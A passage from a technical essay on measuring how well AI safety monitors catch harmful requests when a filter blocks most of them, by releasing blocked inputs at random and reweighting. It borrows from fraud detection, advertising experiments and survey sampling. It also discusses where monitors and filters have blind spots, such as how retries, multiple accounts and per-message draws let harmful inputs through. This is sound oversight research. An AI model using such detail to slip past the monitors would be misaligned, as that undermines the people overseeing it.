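| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

The model would normally have blocked an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, a recall of 0.89. Of the 5,000 released charges, 1,000 were legitimate, so about a fifth of the model's blocks are mistakes. Fraud is much rarer in practice than the 9% in this example. Stripe's *How we built it* puts the rate at about 1 in 1,000 payments, the same as the rate of harmful inputs in the running example. Releasing real blocked charges would therefore reveal far fewer frauds per million charges.

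This calculation gives the filter's recall. Stripe can't always tell from a charge's details whether the cardholder made it, so it has to let some blocked charges through to measure recall. An AI company can often measure its filter's recall by reading blocked requests, and then needs to let some through only to test the later layers.

Stripe also needed released charges to train new models. In Manapat's account, Stripe trained a model on data from 2013, used it to block charges for a year, and then trained a second model the same way on data from 2014. The second model was much worse, and Manapat says that fraudsters adapting did not explain so large a drop. The first model had blocked much of the fraud it could recognise, so the new training data contained few examples of it. In an earlier talk with the same title, he warned that a model trained this way is biased towards the "residual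 fraud" that its predecessor missed. His colleague Senthil Nathan wrote in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat* that new models would "forget" how to detect the fraud that earlier models had caught. Stripe's remedy was to include the released charges in the training data and give each a weight of 20. A team that retrains an AI monitor on filtered traffic could do the same to keep the monitor able to catch blunt requests.

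Manapat later recommends lowering the pass probability as the score rises. A charge that scores 51 could easily be legitimate, while one that scores 100 is almost certainly fraud, so releasing it costs money and reveals little. Each allowed charge then has its own inverse-probability weight. His example has four allowed charges:

| Score | Pass probability | Weight | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | No |
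| 45 | 100% | 1 | Yes |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | 4 | No |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Yes |

The fraudulent charges have a total weight of 6. Blocking everything above 50 would catch 5 of those 6 units, a recall of 0.83. But it would block 9 units in total, so only 5 of the 9 would be fraud. Blocking above 62 would give the same recall with no mistaken blocks. Four charges are far too few for a real decision, but with enough data Stripe can compare many thresholds or new models this way without trying each one on customers.

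A steep curve makes the estimates unstable. If Stripe allows one in 10,000 charges that score 100, each allowed charge counts as 10,000 charges. When Stripe first tracked its recall over a rolling 90-day window, the figure jumped whenever one of these charges entered or left the window. An AI operator would be tempted to use an even steeper curve, since the highest-scoring requests may be the most dangerous to release. If it sets the pass probability to zero for some requests, it loses overlap for them and learns nothing about how later layers would handle them.

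### Estimating a monitor's recall

To apply the same idea to a downstream monitor, write four quantities for each input *i*:

- *h*ᵢ is 1 if the input is harmful and 0 if not.
- *m*ᵢ is 1 if the monitor would flag the input on receiving it, and 0 if not.
- *z*ᵢ is 1 if the input reaches the monitor and 0 if the filter blocks it.
- *p*ᵢ is the pass probability.

The monitor would flag Σ *h*ᵢ*m*ᵢ harmful inputs if it received everything. The operator sees *m*ᵢ only when *z*ᵢ is 1, so it applies the same weighting:

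estimated flags = Σ *z*ᵢ*h*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ

Only *z*ᵢ is random. It equals 1 with probability *p*ᵢ, so *z*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ averages *p*ᵢ × (1/*p*ᵢ) = 1 over many draws. Each term then averages *h*ᵢ*m*ᵢ and the sum averages the true total, so the estimate is unbiased. The estimate from any single draw can still be too high or too low.

This proof holds even if blocked inputs differ from passed ones. It also holds if the filter uses signals that never reach the log, because the random draw doesn't depend on those signals once the operator has set *p*ᵢ. Reweighting ordinary logs would be unreliable in that case. The proof only requires that every harmful input has a pass probability above zero and that the operator records that probability correctly.

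Leaving out *m*ᵢ gives an estimate of the number of harmful inputs. Dividing one sum by the other gives the monitor's stand-alone recall:

estimated recall = (Σ *z*ᵢ*h*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ) / (Σ *z*ᵢ*h*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

A ratio of two unbiased estimates is not exactly unbiased, but the bias shrinks quickly as the sample grows. The ratio also usually varies less from draw to draw, because a draw that releases too many harmful inputs raises both the numerator and the denominator.

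In the running example, the filter blocks 9,900 inputs, of which 900 are harmful. A 10% release sends on about 990 of them. About 90 of those are harmful, and the monitor flags about 86, so four or five get past both layers. The monitor also receives the 100 harmful inputs that passed the filter normally and flags 40 of them. Using the exact average of 85.5 flags, and counting each released input ten times, the estimate is:

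(40 + 855) / (100 + 900) = 89.5%

A real draw would differ somewhat. If it released 97 harmful inputs and the monitor flagged 92 of them, the ratio would be (40 + 920) / (100 + 970), or 89.7%. Dividing the same 960 estimated flags by the true total of 1,000 harmful inputs would give 96%.

The operator should also report recall separately for released harmful inputs (about 95%) and for those that passed the filter normally (40%). Anyone who saw only the first figure might think the monitor was catching most of the harmful inputs that currently get past the filter.

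Reviewers have to label released inputs whether or not the monitor flagged them. If they read only a random share *r* of a group, each input they read gets a weight of 1/(*p* × *r*). In the example, they could read all 990 released inputs but would have to sample the 990,100 that passed normally.

The model's own refusals reduce the evidence about output monitors. If the model refuses 60 of the 90 released harmful requests, the monitor has only 30 harmful answers to judge. Its recall on those 30 is still useful, because they are a random sample of the harmful answers that the filter normally prevents.

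### Estimating what a different filter would have done

Random pass-through is a form of *counterfactual evaluation*, which uses logs from one policy to estimate what would have happened under another. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, developed the approach for advertising on Microsoft's Bing search engine. Manapat says a Microsoft and Facebook paper on advertising inspired Stripe's method, and it was probably this one.

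Bottou and colleagues distinguish two ways to answer such questions. In a *replay*, the analyst runs the new system on old inputs, as when testing an image classifier on stored pictures. This requires knowing how every step between the change and the outcome works. The analyst can instead reweight the outcomes of a randomised system, which requires knowing only the probabilities at the step that changes. An AI company can replay a monitor that reads stored requests. But it can't calculate how a user will respond to an answer, so it needs randomisation to study conversations that continue after a blocked request is let through.

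The operator can estimate how the system would perform under a new filter without running it. If the new filter would pass input *i* with probability *p*\*ᵢ, the operator weights each observed case by *p*\*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ. Setting *p*\*ᵢ to 1 for every input corresponds to having no filter. The previous section's lenient filter would pass 300 of the 900 harmful inputs that the strict one blocks. With a 10% release under the strict filter, about 30 of those 300 reach the monitor, which flags about 27. Each of the 30 counts ten times, so the operator would expect the lenient filter to let through 300 more harmful inputs and the monitor to catch 270 of them, raising the system's misses from 60 to 90.

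Bottou and colleagues tested the method on the minimum score an ad needs to appear above Bing's search results. They multiplied this minimum by a random factor, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, and collected data on 22 million result pages over five weeks. They used the data to predict how other minimums would affect the number of ads shown, how often people clicked and Bing's revenue. Their predictions for an 18% lower minimum closely matched the results from a second group of pages that used it. The randomisation slightly increased the number of ads at the top of the page but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

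An AI operator could also vary its threshold instead of flipping a coin for each blocked input. Suppose it draws a new threshold between 0.7 and 0.9 for every input, with all values equally likely. An input scoring 0.85 then has a 25% chance of passing, because it passes only if the threshold is above 0.85. If it passes, it gets a weight of 4, regardless of which threshold was drawn. Inputs scoring above 0.9 never pass, so this design gives no information about the requests that the filter rates most dangerous.

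The ratio form can hide a gap like this. Bottou and colleagues warn that dividing by the sum of the weights gives wrong results when some cases are poorly explored. An operator can check for gaps by adding up the weights of every input that got through, including harmless ones. In the running example, the total is 990,100 + (990 × 10) = 1,000,000, which matches the number of inputs received. If engineers had quietly exempted the 2,000 highest-scoring inputs from release, the total would be only about 998,000. The recall estimate would look normal but leave out those inputs.

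Bottou and colleagues drop cases whose weights exceed a set limit, then calculate how far the missing cases could move the answer. The resulting uncertainty range has two parts, one from ordinary sampling error and one from dropped or unexplored cases. If sampling error is the larger part, the operator should run the same design for longer. If the dropped or unexplored cases account for more, extra data from the same design will hardly help, and the operator needs to raise some pass probabilities.

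### Adding a model of outcomes

Weighting uses only the inputs that got through, but the operator also has the text of those that did not. It could train a model to predict whether the monitor would flag each one. Predictions alone can be badly wrong, so Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine them with weighting. If *q*ᵢ is the predicted chance that the monitor flags input *i*, their estimator becomes:

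estimated flags = Σ *h*ᵢ × [*q*ᵢ + *z*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) / *p*ᵢ]

The first term in the brackets is the prediction, which the operator has for every input. The second term corrects that prediction using the released inputs, where the operator can compare it with what the monitor did.

For example, suppose reviewers have read all the blocked inputs and found 900 harmful ones. A request monitor, which reads only requests, flags 810 of them, and the operator uses its verdicts to predict what an output monitor would flag. In the draw that released 97 harmful inputs, the request monitor had flagged 87 and the output monitor flagged 92. The operator multiplies the difference of five by ten and adds the resulting 50 to 810, for an estimate of 860 flags. The true number is 855. Simple weighting would have multiplied 92 by ten and given an estimate of 920, which is more than the total number of harmful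 inputs.

The estimator is called *doubly robust* because it is unbiased if either the predictions or the pass probabilities are right. If both are wrong, the bias is the product of the two errors. Suppose a software fault releases 9% of blocked inputs while the log records 10%. Simple weighting would estimate the monitor's recall on the 900 harmful inputs at 85.5% instead of 95%. With predictions five percentage points too low, the doubly robust estimate would be 94.5%.

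Dudík and colleagues tested the methods on nine public classification datasets after hiding most of the outcomes. Using predictions alone misstated a classifier's error rate by 6 to 28 percentage points. Simple weighting and the doubly robust method both had almost no bias, and the doubly robust estimates usually varied less. In a test estimating the average number of visits to a web portal, the doubly robust method's typical error was 13.6% smaller on average. The gains could be much larger when training new classifiers. On one digit-recognition dataset, filling in missing outcomes with doubly robust estimates cut the trained classifier's error rate from 64% to 9%.

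A prediction model may add little to the ratio form for measuring a monitor's recall. In the running example, the ratio form estimates how many of the 900 blocked harmful inputs the output monitor would flag by multiplying 900 by the share of released harmful inputs that it flagged. Over repeated 10% releases, this estimate would have a standard deviation of about 20. The standard deviation would be about 88 with simple weighting, and about 25 with predictions from a monitor that is cheap to run and agrees with the output monitor on 92% of the 900 inputs. The output monitor flags 95% of these inputs, so there is little variation left to predict. Predictions would help more if it caught about half of the blocked inputs and the operator could tell from the text which half.

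### Retries, bans and long conversations

The proof above treats the stream of inputs as fixed, but people react to blocks. Manapat gives the example of a fraudster who tries the same card ten times in a row. If each attempt separately has a 10% chance of being let through, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

Retries also change what the estimate measures. Imagine 100 users, each with one harmful request that the filter blocks. Half give up after a block. The other half retry until an attempt gets through or they have made ten attempts, averaging 6.5 each. Suppose the monitor would catch 95% of requests from users who give up and 70% from those who persist. The weighted estimate across all attempts is 73%, because persistent users sent most of them. Without a filter, each user would have sent one request, and the monitor would have caught 82.5% of them. The operator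 can recover this figure by counting only attempts that did not follow a block.

Bans can distort the result even more. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that after a high-confidence policy violation, the company blocks the identifier a developer has assigned to the user, and all later GPT-5 requests with that identifier fail. For example, a monitor might always catch harmful requests from ten users and always miss those from ten others. If each user plans ten harmful requests, one flag leads to a ban, and, for simplicity, the filter releases everything, the first group sends 10 requests in total and the second sends 100. The monitor's apparent recall is 10 out of 110, or 9%, although without bans it would have caught half of the planned requests. Counting only each user's first harmful request gives the correct 50%.

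A conversation can continue after a blocked input is released, so later inputs need weights too. If an opening request with a 10% chance of release gets through, the user may ask a follow-up that the filter would pass without a random draw. The follow-up's own pass probability is 1, but it exists only because the opening was released, so it should count ten times. In general, an input's weight should be one divided by the product of all the pass probabilities up to that point in the conversation.

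The chance that a whole conversation gets through falls quickly as the number of messages the filter would block rises. If each message is drawn separately, a conversation of five messages that would all normally be blocked has a one in 100,000 chance of getting through in full. Monitors designed to detect harm that builds up over a conversation would almost never receive a complete conversation of this kind.

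Reviewers can also bias the result if they know which inputs the filter flagged for blocking, since they may read those more suspiciously. Mixing released inputs with ordinary ones and hiding the filter's and monitor's verdicts from reviewers reduces this risk. Because released inputs carry large weights, mistakes in labeling them have a large effect on the result.

### Randomising by message, conversation or account

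Many of these problems depend on how often the operator makes a new random draw. Manapat recommends treating a whole payment session as one event and either releasing or blocking all of its attempts. An AI operator could make one draw per conversation or per account.

| One draw per | Chance of seeing all of a five-message conversation that the filter would block throughout | Chance that ten attempts get a release | Suits |
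|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 1 in 100,000 | 65% | Monitors that judge single messages |
| Conversation | 1 in 10 | 65% if each attempt starts a new conversation | Monitors that judge answers or whole exchanges |
| Account | 1 in 10 | 10% unless the user opens more accounts | Studying how people react to a looser filter |

Bottou and colleagues randomised single page views, regardless of user, because they wanted to predict the effects of a change before users or advertisers reacted to it. To capture those reactions, companies usually assign each user to one version of a product for a couple of months. An AI company would likewise have to choose whether to randomise by message, conversation or account. Randomising by message or conversation lets it measure how monitors handle the requests people send now. If it randomises by account, it can also learn whether people send more harmful requests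 after the filter stops blocking them.

Account-level draws also have weaknesses. Someone with ten accounts has a 65% chance of having at least one in the released group, and people can pass on what they learn to users in the other group. A few very active accounts may also supply most of the harmful inputs, so thousands of messages can provide much less evidence than the same number of messages from separate accounts. An attacker whose account is in the released group can keep getting past the filter until the trial ends.

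A compromise is to make one random draw per account per day. Software can calculate the draw from the account identifier, the date and a secret key, so retrying on the same day gives the same result and no extra chance of getting through. A daily draw also limits how long any one account stays in the released group. For most output monitors, this is probably a better starting point than a new draw for every message.

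The definition of a miss should match the unit as well. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a miss when a monitor never raises an alarm during an unsafe sequence. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, instead divide conversations into chunks, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation. Their probe for Reflection AI's Beam model caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in prepared test conversations, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used a separate language model to read the text. A monitor that catches only the last of five harmful chunks in a conversation has a recall of 20% by chunk and 100% by conversation, although it may have raised the alarm too late to prevent the harm.

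### What AI developers have published

No AI developer appears to have published results from letting blocked inputs through at random, though a company could do this internally without saying so. The closest published methods use live traffic or stored conversations but do not release blocked inputs at random.

Cunningham and colleagues ran Anthropic's production cascade in a *shadow deployment*, where it scored live traffic without acting on it. The cascade flagged 0.05% of queries over a month. That rate measures how often it would interrupt users, not how many harmful queries it missed. The researchers relied on people attacking the system for evidence about misses.

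The forecasting method OpenAI used for GPT-5.6 is a replay in Bottou and colleagues' sense. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that past conversations give a new model few signs that it is being tested. With enough conversations, the main difficulty left is spotting misbehaviour in the simulated replies. But if a filter or ban ended a conversation early, there are no later user messages to replay.

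Alfano and colleagues also replayed stored attacks that the security company Gray Swan had made against Beam. They estimate that the success rate would fall from 8.27% to 0.56% if every attack their probe flagged by the end of the response counted as blocked. The attackers had not faced the probe, so they could not change their approach after a flag.

Routine updates are a convenient time for developers to randomise. In August 2026, Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards, which cut biology-related diversions to a less capable model by about 85% in the company's tests (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). If Anthropic had first given the update to a random half of accounts for a week, it could have measured how Fable 5 and its later monitors handled requests that the old safeguards would have diverted. Comparing the two halves would also have shown whether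 people sent different requests once the safeguards were looser.

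## How many inputs to sample and how labelling errors distort the result

Releasing blocked inputs at random removes the bias from an estimate of a monitor's recall, but the estimate can still be very imprecise. Its margin of error depends mainly on how many harmful cases the sample contains, and harmful cases are rare.

### What a clean result proves

If a monitor misses a share *m* of harmful inputs, the chance that it catches all *n* in a random sample is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *m* at which this chance falls to 5%:

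(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. That guide also advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, since a count of zero may only mean that nobody checked carefully.

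To show that a monitor misses less than 1% of blocked harmful inputs, an operator therefore has to test it on about 300 of them and find no misses. In the running example, one blocked input in eleven is harmful, so the operator has to release about 3,300 blocked inputs. If the operator releases 10% of blocked inputs, that takes 3.3 million inputs of ordinary traffic. At 1%, it takes 33 million.

Even then, the plan works only if the monitor's true miss rate is well below the target. A monitor that misses 0.5% of harmful inputs has only a 22% chance of catching all 300. After one miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the operator needs over 470 cases to bring it back to 1%. The monitor in the running example misses 5% of blocked harmful inputs, so releasing 300 of them live would let about 15 past both layers.

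The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If the 300 cases are spread evenly over ten kinds of harm, finding no misses puts an upper bound of 1% on the overall miss rate, but only about 10% on the miss rate for each kind.

Most operators would start with far fewer than 300 cases. The table compares a 1% release with a 10% release from the million inputs in the running example.

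| | 1% release | 10% release |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs released | 9 | 90 |
| Upper bound on miss rate if the monitor catches all | 28% | 3.3% |
| Chance of no misses if the true miss rate is 5% | 63% | 1% |
| 95% interval after a plausible result | 0.3% to 48% (1 miss) | 2% to 12% (5 misses) |
| Resulting range for stand-alone recall | 51% to 94% | 83% to 92% |

With nine harmful cases, a monitor that misses one harmful input in twenty will usually catch them all. Nine cases are still useful, though. The range for stand-alone recall was 4% to 94% from the log alone, and the small release raises the lower end to 51%. Narrowing an interval further takes many more cases, since halving its width requires about four times as many harmful ones.

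### Sampling some inputs more often than others

Finding the harmful inputs that got past both layers is harder still, because only about one unflagged input in 16,500 is harmful. If reviewers read 22,900 randomly chosen unflagged inputs, they would find one or two of the 60 harmful ones.

Reviewers can do better by reading suspicious inputs more often and weighting the results. Let *y*ᵢ be what input *i* adds to the total, such as 1 for a missed harmful input and 0 for anything else, and let *p*ᵢ be its chance of being sampled. With inverse-probability weighting and independent draws, the variance of the estimated total is:

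variance = Σ *y*ᵢ² × (1 − *p*ᵢ) / *p*ᵢ

The operator doesn't know *y*ᵢ in advance, but can predict the average value of *y*ᵢ² for similar inputs, *v*ᵢ. Sampling the input also has a cost *c*ᵢ, which could be a reviewer's time or the expected harm from a release. Raising *p*ᵢ slightly reduces the variance at a rate of *v*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ² and adds cost at a rate of *c*ᵢ. The budget is best spent when the ratio of these two rates is the same for every input, which gives:

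*p*ᵢ proportional to √(*v*ᵢ / *c*ᵢ)

If the operator combines weighting with predictions, as in the doubly robust method, only the prediction errors add to the variance. For an input that the monitor has a chance *q*ᵢ of flagging, *v*ᵢ becomes *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ), which is largest when *q*ᵢ is 50%. If releasing either input would do the same expected harm, one with a 50% chance of being flagged should have five times the release probability of one with a 99% chance. If releasing the first would do 25 times as much expected harm, the two should have equal release probabilities.

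The formula can give a sampling probability of almost zero where the prediction is very confident. Confident predictions can be wrong, so the operator should set a minimum probability that preserves overlap, even if this makes the sample slightly less efficient in theory.

Now suppose a cheap risk score divides the 990,060 unflagged inputs in the running example into two groups. (This ignores the monitor's false alarms.)

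| Risk score | Inputs | Missed harmful inputs | Share read | Weight | Expected finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 1% | 9,900 | 45 | 1 in 3 | 3 | 15 |
| The rest | 980,160 | 15 | 1 in 50 | 50 | 0.3 |

Reviewers again read about 22,900 inputs, but the standard error of the estimated total falls from 50 to 29. The estimate still varies widely between samples. There is a 74% chance that the sample contains none of the 15 low-scoring misses, in which case the estimate is about 45. If it contains one, that miss counts as 50 and the estimate rises to about 95. Over many samples, the estimates average to the true total of 60.

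*Effective sample size* expresses how much unequal weights reduce the information in a sample. The usual formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, is:

effective sample size = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²

where *w*ᵢ is each case's weight. Equal weights give the actual number of cases. Fifteen misses with a weight of 3 and one with a weight of 50 give 95² / 2,635, or about 3.4, so the 16 misses are worth little more than three equally weighted ones. If the operator applies the formula to all 22,900 inputs that reviewers read, the answer is a reassuring 20,000. That figure describes a sample made up almost entirely of harmless inputs, so the operator should also calculate it for the harmful ones alone.

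### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest has used unequal sampling every day for more than a year to estimate the *prevalence* of content that violates its policies, which is the share of a day's views that went to such content. It makes a separate estimate for each policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system.

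Each item's chance of selection is proportional to:

views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The risk score comes from the models Pinterest uses to enforce its rules. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the sample, and Pinterest normally sets both to 1. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance of being sampled above zero. New items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so they can also be sampled.

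A language model that can read images and text then labels each sampled item, using a policy description that specialists have reviewed. Pinterest uses the risk score only to choose items, not to label them. To calculate the estimate, it divides each sampled item's views by the item's selection probability, adds up the results for the violating items, and divides that total by the total for all sampled items. If the enforcement models change, the sample changes too, but dividing by the selection probability compensates for this. The company calculates a 95% interval from how much the weighted results vary, and also resamples the day's data to check whether a few items dominate the estimate.

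The paper gives labelling budgets of 10,000 to 100,000 items a day per policy area as examples, which typically let Pinterest detect a weekly change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence. Using risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times, compared with sampling by views alone.

Dobi and colleagues tested how far to push this in a simulated population of 300,000 items, with a sample of 10,000.

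| Exponent on risk score (γ) | Interval width, relative to γ = 1 | Effective sample size, as a share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 8% |
| 4 | 2.9 | 1% |

Using the score makes the estimate more precise at first because the sample contains more violations, even though the effective sample size falls. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but a few of them had such large weights that the estimate was worse than if the score had been ignored. In another simulation, making the score much less accurate left the estimates unbiased but widened the intervals by 63%. Effective sample size hardly changed despite the wider intervals, so Pinterest also tracks the number of violations in each sample.

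The system samples only items that somebody saw that day, so it excludes any post that a filter removed before anyone viewed it. Prevalence measures what remains after enforcement, and a fall could mean that the filters improved or that people posted less violating material. An AI company that copied the design could estimate how many harmful inputs get past both layers (60 in the running example) but not how many the layers catch (940), so it couldn't calculate a system miss rate from this sample alone.

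### When the labels are wrong

Language models make it affordable to label very large samples, but when a harm is rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false cases than real ones. If a labelling model reads all 990,060 unflagged inputs in the running example and wrongly calls 0.1% of the harmless ones harmful, it adds about 990 false cases to the 60 real ones. An operator who trusted the labels would estimate the system miss rate at 53% instead of the true 6%.

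False alarms matter much less when harmful inputs are common. The same labeller would produce only nine false cases among the 9,000 harmless inputs that the filter blocked, compared with 900 real cases. False alarms can still distort a monitor's measured recall. If the operator releases 10% of blocked inputs, the sample has about 90 harmful inputs and 900 harmless ones. A labeller with a 1% false-alarm rate adds nine false cases, which the monitor correctly does not flag but the operator counts as misses. The monitor's recall on released inputs then appears to be 86% instead of 95%.

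Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let θ be the true share of harmful inputs, *r* the labeller's recall and *e* its false-alarm rate. The share that it labels harmful is:

measured share = *r* × θ + *e* × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (measured share − *e*) / (*r* − *e*)

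Suppose the labeller catches 90% of the 60 harmful inputs and raises false alarms on 0.1% of the others. It labels 1,044 inputs harmful, 54 correctly and 990 wrongly. The correction recovers the true total of 60, but only if the operator knows the false-alarm rate almost exactly. If the true rate is 0.11% and the operator uses 0.10%, the corrected total is 170. If the true rate is 0.09%, the corrected total is minus 50. To get within 30 of the right total, the operator would have to estimate the rate by checking the labels on about five million harmless inputs by hand.

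The approximate variance of the corrected share explains why:

variance ≈ [var(measured share) + θ² × var(*r*) + (1 − θ)² × var(*e*)] / (*r* − *e*)²

When harm is rare, θ² is tiny and (1 − θ)² is almost 1, so uncertainty about false alarms matters far more than uncertainty about recall. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with about ten hand-labelled examples of each kind, then collecting more of the kind that contributes most to the uncertainty. For Pinterest, that means violation-free items. Pinterest normally reports uncorrected figures, and applies the correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence. In the running example, the false-alarm rate is about 95% of measured prevalence.

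It would take less work to have people check every input that the labeller calls harmful. They would read 1,044 inputs instead of five million and, if they judged them correctly, find the 54 real cases. The operator would then only have to correct for the labeller's 90% recall, and dividing 54 by 0.9 gives an estimate of 60 real cases.

That recall figure may be too optimistic. An operator will probably measure it on known harmful examples, but here the labeller has to catch inputs that a filter and a monitor have already missed. If it tends to miss the same kinds of input and catches only half, it will find 30 cases and the operator will estimate 33.

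The correction can also fail if someone measures a labeller's error rates in one setting and reuses them in another. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the mix of correct and incorrect answers changes, as long as the labeller's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. Fiedler (2026) tested this assumption in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using language models that graded other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, the recall minus false-alarm rate of the grader Mistral Large was 0.38 when it graded Qwen 2.5, but only 0.09 when it graded Gemma 3. The correction divides by recall minus false-alarm rate, so a low value magnifies every error. In one subject, using the same error rates for both graded models produced a confident result that favoured the wrong one.

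In an AI safety stack, a labeller's error rates measured on passed traffic may be wrong for blocked traffic. The safest check is to hand-label a random part of the same sample and use the same weights. Pinterest does this because its labeller may be less accurate on high-risk or widely viewed items.

### Adjusting the release rate as results arrive

Everything so far assumes that the operator fixes the sampling probabilities in advance. The operator might prefer to release many inputs at first, then fewer once it has learned which are dangerous. Computer scientists have studied a simple version of this problem since *Apple Tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000). Someone inspects apples one at a time and must taste or discard each one. Tasting a bad apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but only tasting reveals whether the apple was good. Letting an input through a filter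 corresponds to tasting an apple.

Their method starts with an ordinary learning algorithm, one that expects to find out the truth about every apple. With that feedback, the algorithm would taste at most *M*₊ bad apples and discard at most *M*₋ good ones. To make it work when only tasting gives feedback, the method tastes some apples that the algorithm would discard, choosing each with probability √(*M*₋/*T*), where *T* is the total number of apples. The expected number of mistakes is then at most:

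*M*₊ + 2√(*T* × *M*₋)

Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) give a short proof in *Apple Tasting*. The random tastings add at most *T* × √(*M*₋/*T*) = √(*T* × *M*₋) bad apples. When the algorithm wrongly discards good apples, a random tasting corrects it after √(*T*/*M*₋) of them on average, counting the one tasted. It needs at most *M*₋ corrections, which again gives √(*T* × *M*₋). A higher tasting rate would mean tasting more bad apples, and a lower one would mean discarding more good apples.

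For a million inputs and an algorithm that needs at most 100 corrections, the method would release 1% of would-be blocks and make at most *M*₊ + 20,000 mistakes. For 100 million inputs, it would release 0.1% and the second term would be 200,000, so mistakes per input fall as traffic grows. This guarantee holds even for inputs chosen to be difficult, but it assumes that some rule available to the algorithm classifies every input correctly. Raman and colleagues drop that assumption and prove a similar guarantee that compares the algorithm's mistakes with those of the best available rule. Their algorithm changes its probabilities as it learns but never lets the chance of tasting fall below a set minimum, and it weights each result by one over the chance of tasting that input.

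The later paper *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) shows that an algorithm can learn without making random choices, with a slightly higher limit on mistakes. But its records would lack overlap, so an operator couldn't use them to estimate a monitor's recall by weighting. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner choose the order in which it inspects a batch, as a company could with stored requests. For some kinds of rule, mistakes then grow at most logarithmically with the batch size.

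These guarantees limit the total number of mistakes, but not the uncertainty in an operator's estimate of its monitor's miss rate. They also weight all mistakes equally, so helping someone build a weapon counts the same as blocking a chemistry student.

Dennis Wei's *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) lets the two kinds of outcome have different values. A decision-maker such as a lender gains 1 − *c* from each accepted case that turns out well, loses *c* from each that turns out badly, and gets nothing from a rejection. If the lender knew the success rate, it would accept whenever the rate was above *c*. When it has to learn the rate, it should at first accept applicants who look slightly worse than that, because their outcomes will improve later decisions. As outcomes accumulate, the best policy becomes stricter. Wei's *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*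 (2021) extends this to several types of applicant by running a separate policy for each type.

This policy is optimal if the lender values later gains less than earlier ones. It can also permanently stop accepting a group. The lender then sees no more outcomes from that group, so it can't discover that it stopped because of bad luck or that the group has changed. Wei proves that if the lender cares only about its average result over an unlimited future, an optimal policy always keeps some chance of acceptance. An AI operator has a further reason to keep that chance above zero, because attackers change their methods and developers update their monitors.

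Changing the probabilities makes the records harder to analyse. For example, an operator might see few misses on the first day of a trial and cut the release rate for the second, just as a new kind of attack begins.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs blocked | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Monitor would miss | 50 | 500 | 550 (27.5%) |
| Release probability | 10% | 1% | |
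| Harmful inputs released | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Monitor misses among them | 5 | 5 | 10 (9.1%) |

Pooling the released inputs gives a miss rate of 9.1%, because most of them come from the first day. Dividing each released miss by its own day's release probability gives 5 × 10 + 5 × 100 = 550 misses, which is the correct total. But five of the ten released misses now account for 500 of the 550.

Simple averages can mislead even when traffic stays the same. For example, a monitor misses half of harmful inputs, and an operator releases one to test it. The operator stops if the monitor misses that input and otherwise releases one more. Across many such trials, the average miss rate is 62.5%, because an early miss ends the trial while an early catch is averaged with another result. Weighting avoids this bias if the operator sets each sampling probability before the draw and never lets it reach zero.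 Standard confidence intervals may still be too narrow, because they often assume that one result doesn't affect the chance of observing the next.

Some conclusions stay valid however the labels were chosen, but they can require a lot of labels. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) gives a test for deciding that one classifier is better, which is met only when no possible values of the unread labels could reverse the result. The test needed 68% to 91% of 10,000 labels to choose between ways of ranking an image classifier's predictions by confidence. An operator that wants to adapt its release rate with fewer labels could fix the release probabilities for a week at a time, use each completed week's data to set the next week's probabilities, and keep a small constant-rate sample running.

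## Random checks in lending, tax and medicine

Lenders, tax authorities and medical researchers have checked cases that their usual screens would have left unexamined. In the lending example below, the lender granted loans it would normally have refused, which resembles releasing blocked inputs. Random tax audits and biopsies after a normal test are more like reading conversations that a first-stage screen has cleared, because they add a careful check without letting anything extra through.

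### Loans granted at random

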